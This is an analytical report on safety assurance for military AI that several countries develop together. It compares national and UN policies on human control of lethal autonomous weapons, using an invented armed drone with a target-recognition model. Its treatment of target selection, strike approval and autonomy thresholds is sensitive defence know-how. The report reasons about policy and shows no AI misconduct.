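# Safety assurance for military AI built jointly by countries with different doctrines

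## What safety assurance is, and what partners have to agree on

Safety assurance is the work of giving a responsible authority justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long done this for aircraft, ships and ammunition. AI makes it harder because engineers cannot work out a trained model's behaviour from its design, as they can a fuel valve's. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, warned in a notice on AI that the resulting risks may be difficult to quantify in an aircraft's safety case.

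Safety assurance becomes harder still when several countries build the system together, and the United States wants more such projects. *Beyond Barriers* (2026), from the research organisation MITRE, describes a 2025 American strategy that treats allies as partners in acquisition and production, whereas earlier practice treated them more as recipients. Those allies bring their own doctrine (a military's official account of how it fights) and with it their own policies on human control (the part people play in decisions to use force).

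An invented case shows the difficulty. Three countries, A, B and C, jointly design and pay for an armed uncrewed aircraft that uses a trained model to recognise targets. A requires a person to approve each strike. B accepts a supervisor who watches the aircraft work and can veto a strike. C forbids lethal systems that act with no human involvement and leaves the rest open. A, B and C don't represent particular countries, but real policies differ along similar lines.

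### Claims, evidence and argument

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on military AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), defines safety as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, a definition it takes from the ministry's safety standard. It also distinguishes harmful effects from the military effects that commanders intend. On that reading, it is not a safety failure when a weapon strikes the correct vehicle, but it is one when the weapon strikes a school bus or crashes onto friendly troops.

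To show that a system is safe in this sense, engineers write an assurance case, a structured document made of claims, evidence and an argument linking the two. *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, from Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, uses "assurance case" and "safety case" to mean the same thing. The UK Ministry of Defence's safety standard, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A safety case therefore applies only to that application and environment, not to the system in general.

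*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) sets out the roles of claims, evidence and argument. Claims state what must be true for the system to count as acceptable. Evidence is what people have observed of the system. The argument explains why evidence gathered under particular conditions supports a claim about the system in service. For the invented aircraft, one claim might be that in daylight, over open country, the model mistakes civilian lorries for military vehicles at no more than an agreed rate. The evidence would be results from labelled images and test-range flights. The argument would have to explain why the lorries on the range resemble those in the theatre of war, and why the model on the test aircraft is the same one the squadrons will fly.

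Each element can be missing, and the results differ. A claim with no evidence behind it is an assertion. Evidence with no claim to serve is a pile of data that satisfies a process and helps nobody decide anything. Richard and colleagues worry most about a third situation, in which both are present and the link between them is bad. Suppose every civilian lorry in the trials stood still. The recognition figures may be excellent, and they give very little ground for a claim about lorries moving in a column. A reader who checks only that claims and test reports both exist will miss this, which is one reason why partners need to see each other's arguments as well as each other's scores. (For AI agents, which choose their own tools and keep memories between tasks, the same researchers think the argument is generally the weak link.)

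### Testing, evaluation and the decision to field

Approving a system involves three jobs, which people often lump together as "testing" and which different countries may do in a joint programme. Testing produces data about how the system behaves under stated conditions. Evaluation means judging that data against stated criteria. The third job is deciding whether to field the system, which means weighing the evaluation together with operational need, cost and schedule. Richard and colleagues note that an authority outside the test organisation typically makes this decision.

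British rules separate the last job from the others quite strictly. A contractor may gather the evidence and write the safety case, but under the UK Ministry of Defence's standard only an "accountable person" can judge that the remaining risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than the added safety is worth. In military aviation, the holders of designated posts such as the Aviation Duty Holder make this judgement. Under the same standard, the official who acquires the system relies on one safety case, while the official who operates it assesses safety afresh for the particular command and may produce a separate operating safety case where the circumstances differ.

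A joint programme could follow that split, with a common acquisition case and a separate operating case for each country. The split also shows why partners can reach different decisions from the same results without anyone making a mistake. If country A has crewed aircraft for the same missions and country B has none, B may reasonably accept an error rate that A rejects.

An approval has to specify the configuration and operating envelope it covers. The configuration is the exact combination of hardware, software, trained model, data and settings. The operating envelope is the set of environments, targets, tasks and time limits for which somebody has assured the system. The UK Ministry of Defence's AI directive requires teams to define the approved operating context clearly and to monitor whether the system stays within it. It warns that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside that context,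 or guarantee that it will be free from error even within it.

Not all test data serves assurance. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, guidance last updated in January 2026, describes assurance as one of several important uses of testing and says testers should spend more effort on improving performance in battle. It also says software-defined systems may need updates within minutes or hours. A partner who receives a large file of test results should therefore ask what the testers wanted to find out. Trials that helped designers raise the detection rate may not have addressed the lorry question.

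### Co-development and other ways of working with an ally

The Defense Security Cooperation University (DSCU, 2024), which trains American officials who deal with foreign militaries, defines co-development in its glossary as a joint development project between the US government and a foreign government "to satisfy a common requirement". More generally, co-development means that two or more states jointly design and pay for a system. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) contrasts this with a sale, since participants contribute money, staff, facilities or information and receive a share of what the project produces, rather than acting as buyer and seller.

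Under the other arrangements, a partner has less influence and usually sees less of the evidence. Contracts vary, so the table gives typical positions.

| Arrangement | What the partner does | Influence on the design | Access to safety evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-development | Helps to set requirements, design and pay | Substantial, though rarely equal | Whatever the founding agreement grants |
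| Licensed production | Builds an existing design under licence | Small, mostly local modifications | Manufacturing data; the safety reasoning only if the licence includes it |
| Purchase | Buys a finished system | Little or none | What the seller chooses or contracts to release |
| Fighting alongside an ally | Uses its own equipment beside the ally's | None | None by right |

Timing explains much of the difference. According to DSCU's *Systems Acquisition and International Armaments Cooperation* (2024), the United States generally sells a major system through its government sales channel only after operational testing is complete and full-rate production is approved, unless the sale has a waiver. So by the time a buyer gets involved, others have already written the safety claims and gathered the evidence with another country's forces in mind. The buyer still has its full safety duties. The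 UK Ministry of Defence, for example, applies its safety standard equally to equipment bought through the American channel. If the developer worked to a different standard, the contractor must show that it yields equivalent evidence and make good any shortfall.

Licensed production transfers the ability to make a product. DSCU explains that an American manufacturing licence authorises the export of technical data for production, and that the product may be a heavily modified version of one that US forces use, or one that they do not use at all. A factory can follow this data perfectly without knowing why the designers set a threshold where they did. Licensed production is easily confused with cooperative production, in which each partner makes certain components for all the partners' aircraft, usually because the same countries developed the aircraft together.

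Real programmes blur these distinctions. The F-35 fighter is flown both by countries that helped develop it and by countries that only bought it. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024) lists nineteen governments that have agreed to buy the jet, of which seven are partners sharing the cost of development with the United States. The partners did not all have the same status. Britain joined in 1995 with a part in setting requirements and design, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the programme later sorted its eight foreign participants into three levels according to how much they paid. The Mark 48 torpedo programme is simpler. Since 2003 the American and Australian navies have developed, produced, tested and supported the torpedo together under an agreement that fixes each side's contribution. Under the version in force from 2009 to 2019, they split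 an estimated $407 million 85 to 15, making Australia's share about $61 million.

Partners can help pay for development and still lack access to the evidence. Hunt (2025), in *Access denied?*, reports that even leading F-35 partners such as Britain and Italy lack full access to the aircraft's core technologies and source code. Some operators have restricted access to parts of their software reprogramming to protect national secrets, but the work still takes place in the United States, according to TWZ's *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*. The founding agreement sets these terms. DSCU lists the rights to use a project's results among the basic terms that participants must settle, along with who does the work and who pays.

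Contract terms and export controls can limit the safety evidence a partner sees. The British standard warns that a safety case "might not be deliverable" unless the contract provides for it, and that foreign export controls may keep auditors from seeing records they need. A partner might therefore receive only the safety case report, which summarises the arguments in the full case, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024). In the example of the invented aircraft, C might receive a summary which states that the model passed its trials but omits that the lorries were parked.

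Allies that fight together but don't build systems together have no claim on each other's designs, but they cannot ignore them, because one country's AI may send target reports to another country's headquarters. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, warned that if such systems rest on different doctrinal, legal and policy assumptions, coalitions risk fielding equipment that some members cannot use. The same study recommends using existing test agreements, under which countries pay to use each other's ranges or run trials jointly. States that never designed anything together could use these agreements to produce shared evidence.

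### What it means to have no shared command

Partners lack a shared command when no single person can order all their forces to use a system, restrict it or stop it, and no single approval puts it into service for all of them. Each state keeps its own approving authority and chain of command, issues its own rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force), and answers to its own courts.

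A joint programme office can award contracts, commission trials and keep the record of configurations, but it cannot relieve a national official of the duty to decide. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive gives one country's version of that duty. When British forces use AI developed elsewhere, a Responsible AI Senior Officer, acting through delegated staff, "must" be satisfied that it meets British policy. When Britain shares its own AI with a partner, the same officer "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, that the partner's use will be in line with that policy. The directive defines "must" as compulsory and "should" as recommended practice, so the duty is weaker where the ministry has no authority over the user. The ministry accepts that partners may develop or use AI in ways incompatible with British policy, and commits itself to applying the relevant British legal and ethical framework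 to AI that it uses abroad.

Those rules bind only Britain, and other states divide the work differently. But any country with a comparable duty must still make its own decision, even if a joint office's certificate informs it.

In the invented programme, A's commander and B's commander could fly identical aircraft over the same area on the same night under different orders, each lawful in the commander's own country. A might also attach a national caveat, a limit that one state places on how its forces or equipment may be used in a joint operation, and refuse to let its aircraft strike on B's instructions. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that suppliers' legal duties might also vary with the place of manufacture, supply and operation, and an aircraft from three countries has several places of each.

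### The four matters to settle

No higher authority can impose an answer on the partners, so they have to agree on what human control to require, what standard of proof to apply, when an approval is valid and how to handle failures.

The human-control requirement comes first because it supplies the most important claims in the assurance case. For A, the engineers must show that no weapon leaves the aircraft until a person has approved that strike, and that the person had enough information to judge. For B, they must show that a supervisor can notice a bad strike and stop it in time, even when the radio link is poor. These claims need different trials. An aircraft that always waited for approval would probably meet all three countries' requirements, but it would be slower, which B may not accept. C's policy rules out an aircraft with no human involvement but gives the engineers no further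 guidance, so C's officials must choose a form of human control, which their government has not yet done, before the design is fixed.

Partners who agree on the claim must also agree on how much evidence is enough, and what kind. National rules seldom specify an amount. The UK Ministry of Defence asks for confidence in proportion to the risk that failure would bring, which is sensible but leaves two competent evaluators plenty of room to disagree. If A insists on live flights and B is content with simulation, they should find out before the trials begin. Otherwise, they will have to pay for a second set of trials or ask A's approving authority to accept less than it would at home.

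Partners need to know who gave an approval, which configuration and envelope it covers, and when it expires. Suppose B retrains the recognition model on pictures from its own exercises. A's approval then covers a model that B no longer flies, and B's new trials may be of no use to A as evidence. Under mutual recognition, one state's authority accepts another's approval without repeating the work, so the partners would need to say whether recognition survives such a change. Richard and colleagues propose that evidence about changing systems should carry defined expiry conditions, and that somebody should be responsible for any remaining uncertainty. In a joint programme, that person or body will belong to one of the partner states.

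Partners also have to agree on what happens when a system fails. Britain's directive requires commanders to take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until there has been a review at the appropriate level. The invented aircraft has three such levels and three holders of stop authority, the power to suspend use of a system and the technical means to do it. If A's aircraft marks an ambulance as a target, A can ground its own fleet that afternoon, but B and C are flying the same model. Whether they hear about the ambulance, how soon, and whether they receive the recordings all depend on what the partners agreed beforehand, and states tend to keep such recordings to themselves. Military Times reported in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't* (2019) that F-35 partners regarded control over information leaving their countries as critical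 to their cyber security. Norway and Italy set up a software laboratory in Florida so that they could manage their mission data separately from the US military.

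## What each country means by human control of weapons

Nearly every government that publishes a policy on military AI promises to keep people responsible for the use of force, but the promises differ in their wording and in what they apply to. The American one governs how engineers design a weapon, Japan's can stop a research project before it starts, and the European Union's determines which projects get grants. Their legal force also varies, from a binding regulation to a statement that a diplomat read out in Geneva. A, B and C, the three invented countries building an armed aircraft together, would have to resolve these differences before their engineers could write a claim about human control into the assurance case.

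Most of these policies concern the critical functions, which are selecting a target and applying force to it.

### The American directive and its revision

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The 2023 edition requires engineers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". American diplomats said at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018 that "appropriate" was flexible because no single level of judgement suits every weapon. They added that judgement over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon. But the phrase has lacked a clear definition, as Xiaodon Liang points out in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

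The directive defines its categories more exactly. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator action, even if an operator supervises it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. By these definitions, A's preferred aircraft is semi-autonomous because it waits for a person to approve each strike, while the version B would accept, in which a supervisor holds a veto, is autonomous. The requirement of human judgement covers both, but normally only the autonomous aircraft needs approval from senior officials before development starts and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack are exempt from that approval, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the approval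 requirement when the military need is urgent.

The directive binds the department and its forces, but it is not a statute, so a president can order a new version without asking Congress. President Trump did so on 5 June 2026 in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the department 90 days to revise the directive and required it to review the text every year. The 90 days ran out on 3 September. If partners only cite "Directive 3000.09" in their agreement, the meaning of that reference may change whenever the Pentagon publishes a new edition. They would do better to copy the words they rely on into the agreement.

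The order worried some in Congress, partly on behalf of allies. In a letter of 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that weaker safeguards and rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, including among allied forces and in countries that host American troops (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). A host might then withdraw basing or overflight rights, which would give an adversary a motive to cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. Gallego asked whether the department had assessed that danger, what protects civilians in host countries, and whether officials brief allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. His three other questions were about friendly fire against Americans, the balance between speed and protection from manipulation, and the staff assigned to prevent civilian harm.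 He asked about allies only as hosts, not as countries that had helped build the weapons.

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, keeps the phrase and adds features that a tester could look for. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to allow supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to give controllers enough monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets. The draft would write the directive's review process into law and create a repository of failures and near misses. It also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Even if the bill did not become law, the committee's list would help a foreign partner more than the phrase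 does, because engineers can check a shared design against it.

### Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Australia

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, applies the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" to weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry explained that involvement could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set on the system's operation in advance. Britain could therefore accept A's aircraft or B's, and perhaps one with no live supervisor if the limits suited the situation. This is departmental policy, not law. The ministry's directive on dependable AI (JSP 936) turns it into assurance duties.

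British diplomats took the same position at the UN talks this year. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of one session, records the British delegate's reply to Portugal's point that control must be inherently human. The delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep an attack lawful, and that a narrow focus on one moment in a weapon's life would miss the rest.

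In 2021, the ethics committee of the French armed forces ministry distinguished fully autonomous lethal weapons, which France rejects, from partially autonomous ones, which it may develop and use. The committee describes a fully autonomous weapon as one that could change its own operating rules beyond the framework set for it and could act without any commander having assessed the situation. With a partially autonomous weapon, a commander assesses the situation and then assigns the weapon certain tasks, which may include identifying and engaging targets, within limits of time, space and circumstance. The committee's opinion is advisory, but it matches the position French ministers have taken.

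The United States can therefore class a weapon as "autonomous" when France classes it as only "partially autonomous". Suppose B's commander orders the shared aircraft to attack any air-defence radar within a given valley during the next hour. The aircraft is autonomous under the American directive because it selects its own targets. It is partially autonomous in French terms because the commander has assessed the situation and set the limits. Someone who translated the two documents word for word would wrongly conclude that France forbids what the United States allows.

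The best-known German statements are political. In their coalition agreement, the parties that formed the government in 2021 rejected lethal autonomous weapons wholly outside human control and promised to work for an international ban. The agreement bound only those parties, and only while they governed together. At the UN talks in 2022, Germany, France and five other European states proposed to ban lethal systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the others. Italy has supported this two-tier approach. At a meeting in September 2026 to prepare the treaty's review conference, the Italian delegate spoke of judgement and control that people exercise "directly or indirectly", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another machine transcript.

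Australia has put less weight on any single moment of decision. In a 2019 paper for the talks, its government described a "system of control" with many layers, from design, testing and legal checks through training and rules of engagement to evaluation after an operation. No single layer has to provide all the control. The paper describes Australian practice and creates no duty that a foreign partner could enforce. Its layers can help someone writing an assurance case identify kinds of evidence, but the paper doesn't specify who must be watching when the weapon fires.

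### The European Defence Fund's condition

The European Defence Fund pays for military research and development done jointly by companies from several EU countries. Its founding regulation (2021), which is binding EU law, bars the Fund from paying for lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" when they carry out strikes against humans. The Fund may still pay for early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

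The exclusion has three limits. It requires only that human control be possible, so a design could qualify for funding by giving operators a mode in which they decide, even if a country's forces later used another mode. It covers only strikes against humans, and the regulation does not explain whether an attack on a crewed vehicle is one. The invented aircraft hunts military vehicles, most of which have people in them, so the project's lawyers would have to decide whether its attacks count. The exclusion also applies only to the Fund's money, so a member state could build an excluded weapon from its own budget without breaking this rule.

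Within those bounds, though, the condition has more practical force than most of the national phrases, because officials can refuse the grant. Partners who want the money must agree on the control arrangements before they apply.

### Japan's guideline, step by step

Japan has added a procedure to its policy. The Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development*, dated June 2025, covers projects from the first concept to the end of development. It is an internal guideline, not a statute, and in it "AI" means machine learning.

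Officials first ask whether the AI's output affects any function with destructive capability in the system that contains it. If it does not, the project is classified as low-risk, and the office running it does most of the assessment. If it does, the project goes through a legal and policy review before work starts, with legal experts among the reviewers. The ministry cancels projects that fail this review. Those that pass are classified as high-risk and go on to a technical review.

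The legal and policy review applies two requirements. A-1 excludes weapons that nobody could use lawfully under international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) or domestic law. Reviewers check, for instance, whether the concept distinguishes military from civilian objects and allows for precautions before an attack. A-2 excludes lethal autonomous weapons that operate "completely without human involvement". The ministry describes A-2 as a policy choice that it may revise as international discussions progress.

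A-2 can be read in two ways. In the ministry's provisional English translation, the definition lists three features: the weapon operates completely without human involvement, lacks an appropriate level of human judgement, and cannot operate within a responsible chain of command. If a weapon fails only when it has all three, very few will fail. The reviewers' checklist is stricter. Reviewers check whether the concept allows an appropriate level of human judgement and a responsible chain of command, and separately whether the weapon is fully autonomous. A partner should ask Tokyo which reading its reviewers apply.

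The technical review tests whether a prototype can go on meeting A-1 and A-2 once in service. Ministry staff with AI expertise conduct it at several milestones: before the project starts, before design approval, before testing and before operation. They work through seven requirements:

- B-1, human responsibility: the design gives operators control at a suitable time and to a suitable degree, and defines their role.
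- B-2, operator understanding: operators can learn how the system behaves, and the design discourages excessive reliance on it.
- B-3, fairness: developers look for bias in the data and model and keep it to an acceptable level.
- B-4, verifiability and transparency: records of data, methods and algorithms allow later checks.
- B-5, reliability and validity: testers use several measures, and developers consider data that simulate operational conditions.
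- B-6, safety: mechanisms reduce the risk of malfunction or serious accident.
- B-7, legal compliance: the design helps users to stay within the law and internal rules.

Of these, B-1 comes closest to addressing human control, but it does not set a minimum level of it. A design in which a person approves every strike could meet B-1, and so could one in which a person supervises the system.

Japan's guideline has no provisions on joint development with foreign partners, although Japan is building a fighter with Britain and Italy. It doesn't specify whether Japanese reviewers would examine the common design or only Japan's version, or what happens to the other partners' work if the reviewers reject the design. Its appendix offers some common ground by showing how a project office could use the US Department of Defense's responsible AI toolkit to check the technical requirements.

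### What states have agreed at the United Nations and outside it

Outside the UN, the main common text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. By December 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense. Its ten measures are not legally binding. They include legal reviews, senior officials' oversight of high-consequence uses, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but none specifies how much control a person must have over a strike. A partner can infer from a state's endorsement that the state accepts certain good practices in engineering and supervision, but can infer little about whether it would accept B's aircraft.

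The UN talks came closer to a shared definition. They are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

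In a session transcribed by the United Nations, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, recorded the group's understanding that paragraph 25 applies according to what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The group also distinguished a class of targets from a particular group of targets. If planners pick out one formation of vehicles, they have chosen the targets themselves. If they name a type of vehicle and the machine selects which ones to attack, the system still falls under paragraph 25. This distinction is clearer for partners than any of the national phrases. However, if A's aircraft shared software with B's but kept the automatic mode locked, the chair's statement does not settle whether that mode would count as a capability.

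It is less clear which equipment counts as part of the system. The expert group's provisional draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated" combination, whereas the adopted paragraph refers to parts "operating together". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari argues that the new wording covers more. In a network, one sensor may find a target, another node may confirm it and a third may strike, and the roles can change from one mission to the next. Sari suggests that equipment which is not itself a weapon might then need a weapons review, a state's legal check on a new weapon. If C contributed only a surveillance sensor to the joint programme, that sensor might count as part of a lethal autonomous weapon.

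The delegates argued longest about human control. In 2025 the chair's draft used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the chair asking whether this phrase allowed for people exercising control before the system selects a target. By September the wording had become "control and human judgment". According to the United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate explained that the order was changed because the old one could suggest that someone had to control the system continuously while it operated. Britain supported the change. Greece and Canada preferred the old order but could accept the new one.

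Delegates also disputed a suggested edit that bore directly on design. It would have had people keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore's delegate objected that this contradicted the idea of autonomy, and gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene usefully. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted people to control the weapon's effects in a particular attack, but it did not insist on direct control over the machine. It regarded the draft's practical measures, such as limits on area and duration, as a minimum that every user must meet. Canada's delegate did not see them as cumulative obligations.

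Several states thought the result lacked substance. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations transcript of the September preparatory meeting. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, the day before adoption. France named four subjects that still needed work: legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's power to change its own mission parameters, the technical characteristics of tests, and accountability in practice. At least three of these matter a great deal to partners who share a model that one of them may retrain. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch likewise found that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but judged it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

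The report creates no legal duties of its own. Türkiye joined the consensus on that understanding. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate added that nothing in the text requires states to share source code or training data.

In November the treaty's review conference had to decide what to do with the report. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a mandate for a treaty on autonomous weapons to American and Russian opposition. A joint programme that starts now will have to set its requirements without waiting for such a treaty.

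### Four hard cases

Once its crew switches it on, a missile defence system in automatic mode fires at incoming missiles faster than they could approve each shot. All the policies can accommodate this. The American directive classes the system as autonomous but exempts it from senior review if it is supervised and defends a base or crewed ship. Britain can cite the limits that the crew set as human control. In French terms, a commander has handed over a task within a framework. The European regulation expressly allows for defensive countermeasures, and its ban covers only strikes against humans. Japan's A-2 should not rule the system out, because people decide when to activate it and remain in command of it.

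Partners may classify the system differently if it can also shoot down crewed aircraft. Paragraph 25 depends on what a system can do, so this one could count as a lethal autonomous weapon even when it is used only against missiles. That would not make it unlawful, but one partner might put it through the reviews for lethal autonomous weapons while another continued to treat it as ordinary air defence.

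**A loitering munition sent to an area** is a small armed aircraft that circles there until it finds something matching its target profile, then dives into it. The operator chooses the area, the period and the type of target, but not the individual target. It counts as autonomous both in American terms and by the UN chair's line, and the United States normally requires senior review. Britain and France could both accept it with suitable limits, but neither has published a maximum area or flight time. The ICRC told the UN session that the draft measures set no such figures either.

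The type of target may matter more than the munition's flight time. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Earlier drafts had contained this restriction, but the July draft had dropped it. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, which can change before the strike, as when a civilian bus carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary passengers. A civilian lorry carrying ammunition raises the same problem, so under the ICRC's rule the invented aircraft could not attack one unless a person selected it, however good the aircraft's recognition model.

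An officer approves each target on an AI-generated list within seconds, perhaps ten, and may have no information except what the software displays. A weapon that attacks only those targets still looks semi-autonomous under the American directive, because a person selected each one. Paragraph 25 probably does not apply, since a person has intervened. The approval satisfies even A's rule.

The policies address this danger. Japan's B-2 calls for measures against excessive reliance, and the Political Declaration calls for training to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer because a machine gave it. Bangladesh's delegate warned at the UN session that human involvement must not become "merely remote or procedural". But none of the policies sets a minimum time or specifies what the officer must see. In Japan's sorting step, officials could even treat the software as low-risk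 if it runs in a headquarters, apart from any weapon, because they look at destructive functions within the system that contains the AI. A British official could fairly say that ten seconds is inappropriate in most contexts, and a partner could reply that it is appropriate in an artillery duel.

The 2012 edition of the American directive partly covered what happens when an aircraft loses its communications link after a person has approved a strike. It barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft from selecting new targets after losing communications, but allowed it to attack one that an operator had already selected. Under the 2023 edition, a weapon should also stop or seek further instructions if it cannot complete its engagement within the intended time and area. None of the other policies has an equally specific rule, and Türkiye recorded its understanding that the UN text does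 not require constant direct control.

In this case, the hypothetical partner that seemed strictest, A, allows the strike to go ahead because a human has already approved it. B requires a supervisor who can veto the strike, which is impossible without a radio link, so B's aircraft has to break off. C also allows the strike, because it forbids only a complete absence of human involvement. If an ambulance stops beside the vehicle after the link fails, A's rule doesn't specify whether the approval still holds. Engineers who assumed that A's rule was B's rule with more safety added would build the wrong aircraft.

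| Case | Where the policies agree | Where they differ | What the wording does not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal weapon with no human role | No national policy accepts it | Japan cancels the project; the EU withholds money, for strikes against humans | How little involvement counts as none |
| Missile defence in automatic mode | Acceptable within limits that people set | Autonomous for the United States, partially autonomous for France | Whether it counts as lethal if it can also hit crewed aircraft |
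| Loitering munition | People must set limits in advance | The United States normally adds senior review; the EU condition depends on whether the target is human | The largest area and longest flight |
| AI target list | A person answers for each strike | Japan asks for safeguards against over-reliance; the American directive has no special review for it | How long the person needs, and what information |
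| Lost link | None demands a constant link | Only the American directive has a specific rule | Whether approval survives a change at the target |

### Whether the differences are only verbal

There is a good case that the national phrases mean much the same thing. Every government discussed here rejects a weapon that kills with nobody responsible for it, and every one can accept an automatic defence against missiles. "Appropriate", "context-appropriate" and "meaningful" all leave the required degree of control to be decided later by someone who knows the circumstances. A capable lawyer could probably defend a loitering munition with sensible limits under each phrase. Governments can also change phrases when they need to. Australia, Britain, Japan, the United States and other states put their names to one set of draft articles on autonomous weapons at the UN talks in 2023, and the expert group's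 consensus included states that had argued for years over vocabulary.

Countries can also seem to agree only because they use similar words. A survey of foreign policies by Japan's Ministry of Defense accurately describes both Britain and France as opposed to fully autonomous lethal weapon systems, but French officials do not count a weapon as fully autonomous if it chooses its own targets within a commander's limits. Japan's A-2 borrows the American idea of an "appropriate level of human judgment", but the two countries follow different procedures and give different people the power to refuse approval. A Japanese project that fails the test ends before work begins, whereas an American official can waive the senior review in an emergency.

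The arguments in Geneva also suggest that some of the wording matters in practice. If states had accepted a duty to keep control "throughout the operation", Singapore could not have reconciled its air-defence example with the text. A test team would have to demonstrate different things if the listed measures were all compulsory, as the ICRC holds, than if they depended on the situation, as Canada holds. Russia's delegate told the September meeting that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control, which is an argument for keeping the differences.

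On balance the differences are real, but the headline phrases are a poor guide to them. The differences lie in how each country defines its terms, in the reviews that a category triggers, and in operational rules that governments often don't publish. For example, A demands approval of every strike. None of the national policies described here makes this a general rule, so a real country with A's practice would more likely have put it in its rules of engagement, where a foreign engineer might never see it. A, B and C would learn more by asking each ministry whether the aircraft may fire after the link drops than by comparing definitions of autonomy.

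## Building one system for several human-control rules

A test team can't check an aircraft against "appropriate levels of human judgment" until officials turn the phrase into requirements. These must state who has to approve which actions, what that person must be able to see, how long they must have to respond, and what the aircraft does if no answer comes. If A, B and C agree on all of these, they need only one design. Otherwise, they can still build an aircraft together in several ways, each with its own drawbacks.

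### From a policy phrase to a requirement

A's officials might require a qualified operator under A's command to approve each target before the aircraft releases a weapon at it. The operator would have to see a picture less than five seconds old, the model's classification and the ground within the weapon's blast radius, and have at least 15 seconds to decide. If no answer came, the aircraft would keep tracking the target and hold its fire.

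A tester can check each of those sentences. But no national policy supplies the figures of five and 15 seconds, so someone in A's ministry has to choose them and defend the choice. Research on human control gives only general guidance. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier reviews to list the common elements of definitions of meaningful human control: trained operators with clear information, a means of intervening with enough time to understand and decide (the list gives no figure), a predictable and well-tested system, and accountability from design to disposal.

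The number may also have to vary with the target, since fifteen seconds may be ample for a tank in an empty field but far too little for a lorry beside a clinic. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores a state's control of a cyber weapon on five items: how well the state understands the system, how well it can predict, override and later audit it, and how much time it has to intervene. The pass mark rises from 0.875 for a largely civilian target to 0.98 for a wholly civilian one. The paper found no published basis for weighting the five items, so its figures are not suitable for reuse, but the principle of requiring more control for more civilian targets also applies to the aircraft.

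A and B differ most over what should happen when no one responds. If the timer runs out, A's aircraft must hold its fire, while B's must go ahead because nobody has vetoed the strike. Other defaults are possible. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) includes a rule set for a robotic checkpoint that makes the system fall back to defensive monitoring whenever a person's intent is ambiguous.

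*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software security, offers a test for when a machine may act without waiting for approval. An accountable person approves a class of actions in advance, and every action in the class must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. Any other action needs separate approval or is kept out of the machine's reach. By that test, the aircraft could turn back or point its camera elsewhere on its own, but could never release a bomb that way. B would reply that its supervisor makes up for this, but whether that is true depends on how fast the targets arrive.

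### Twenty targets in a minute

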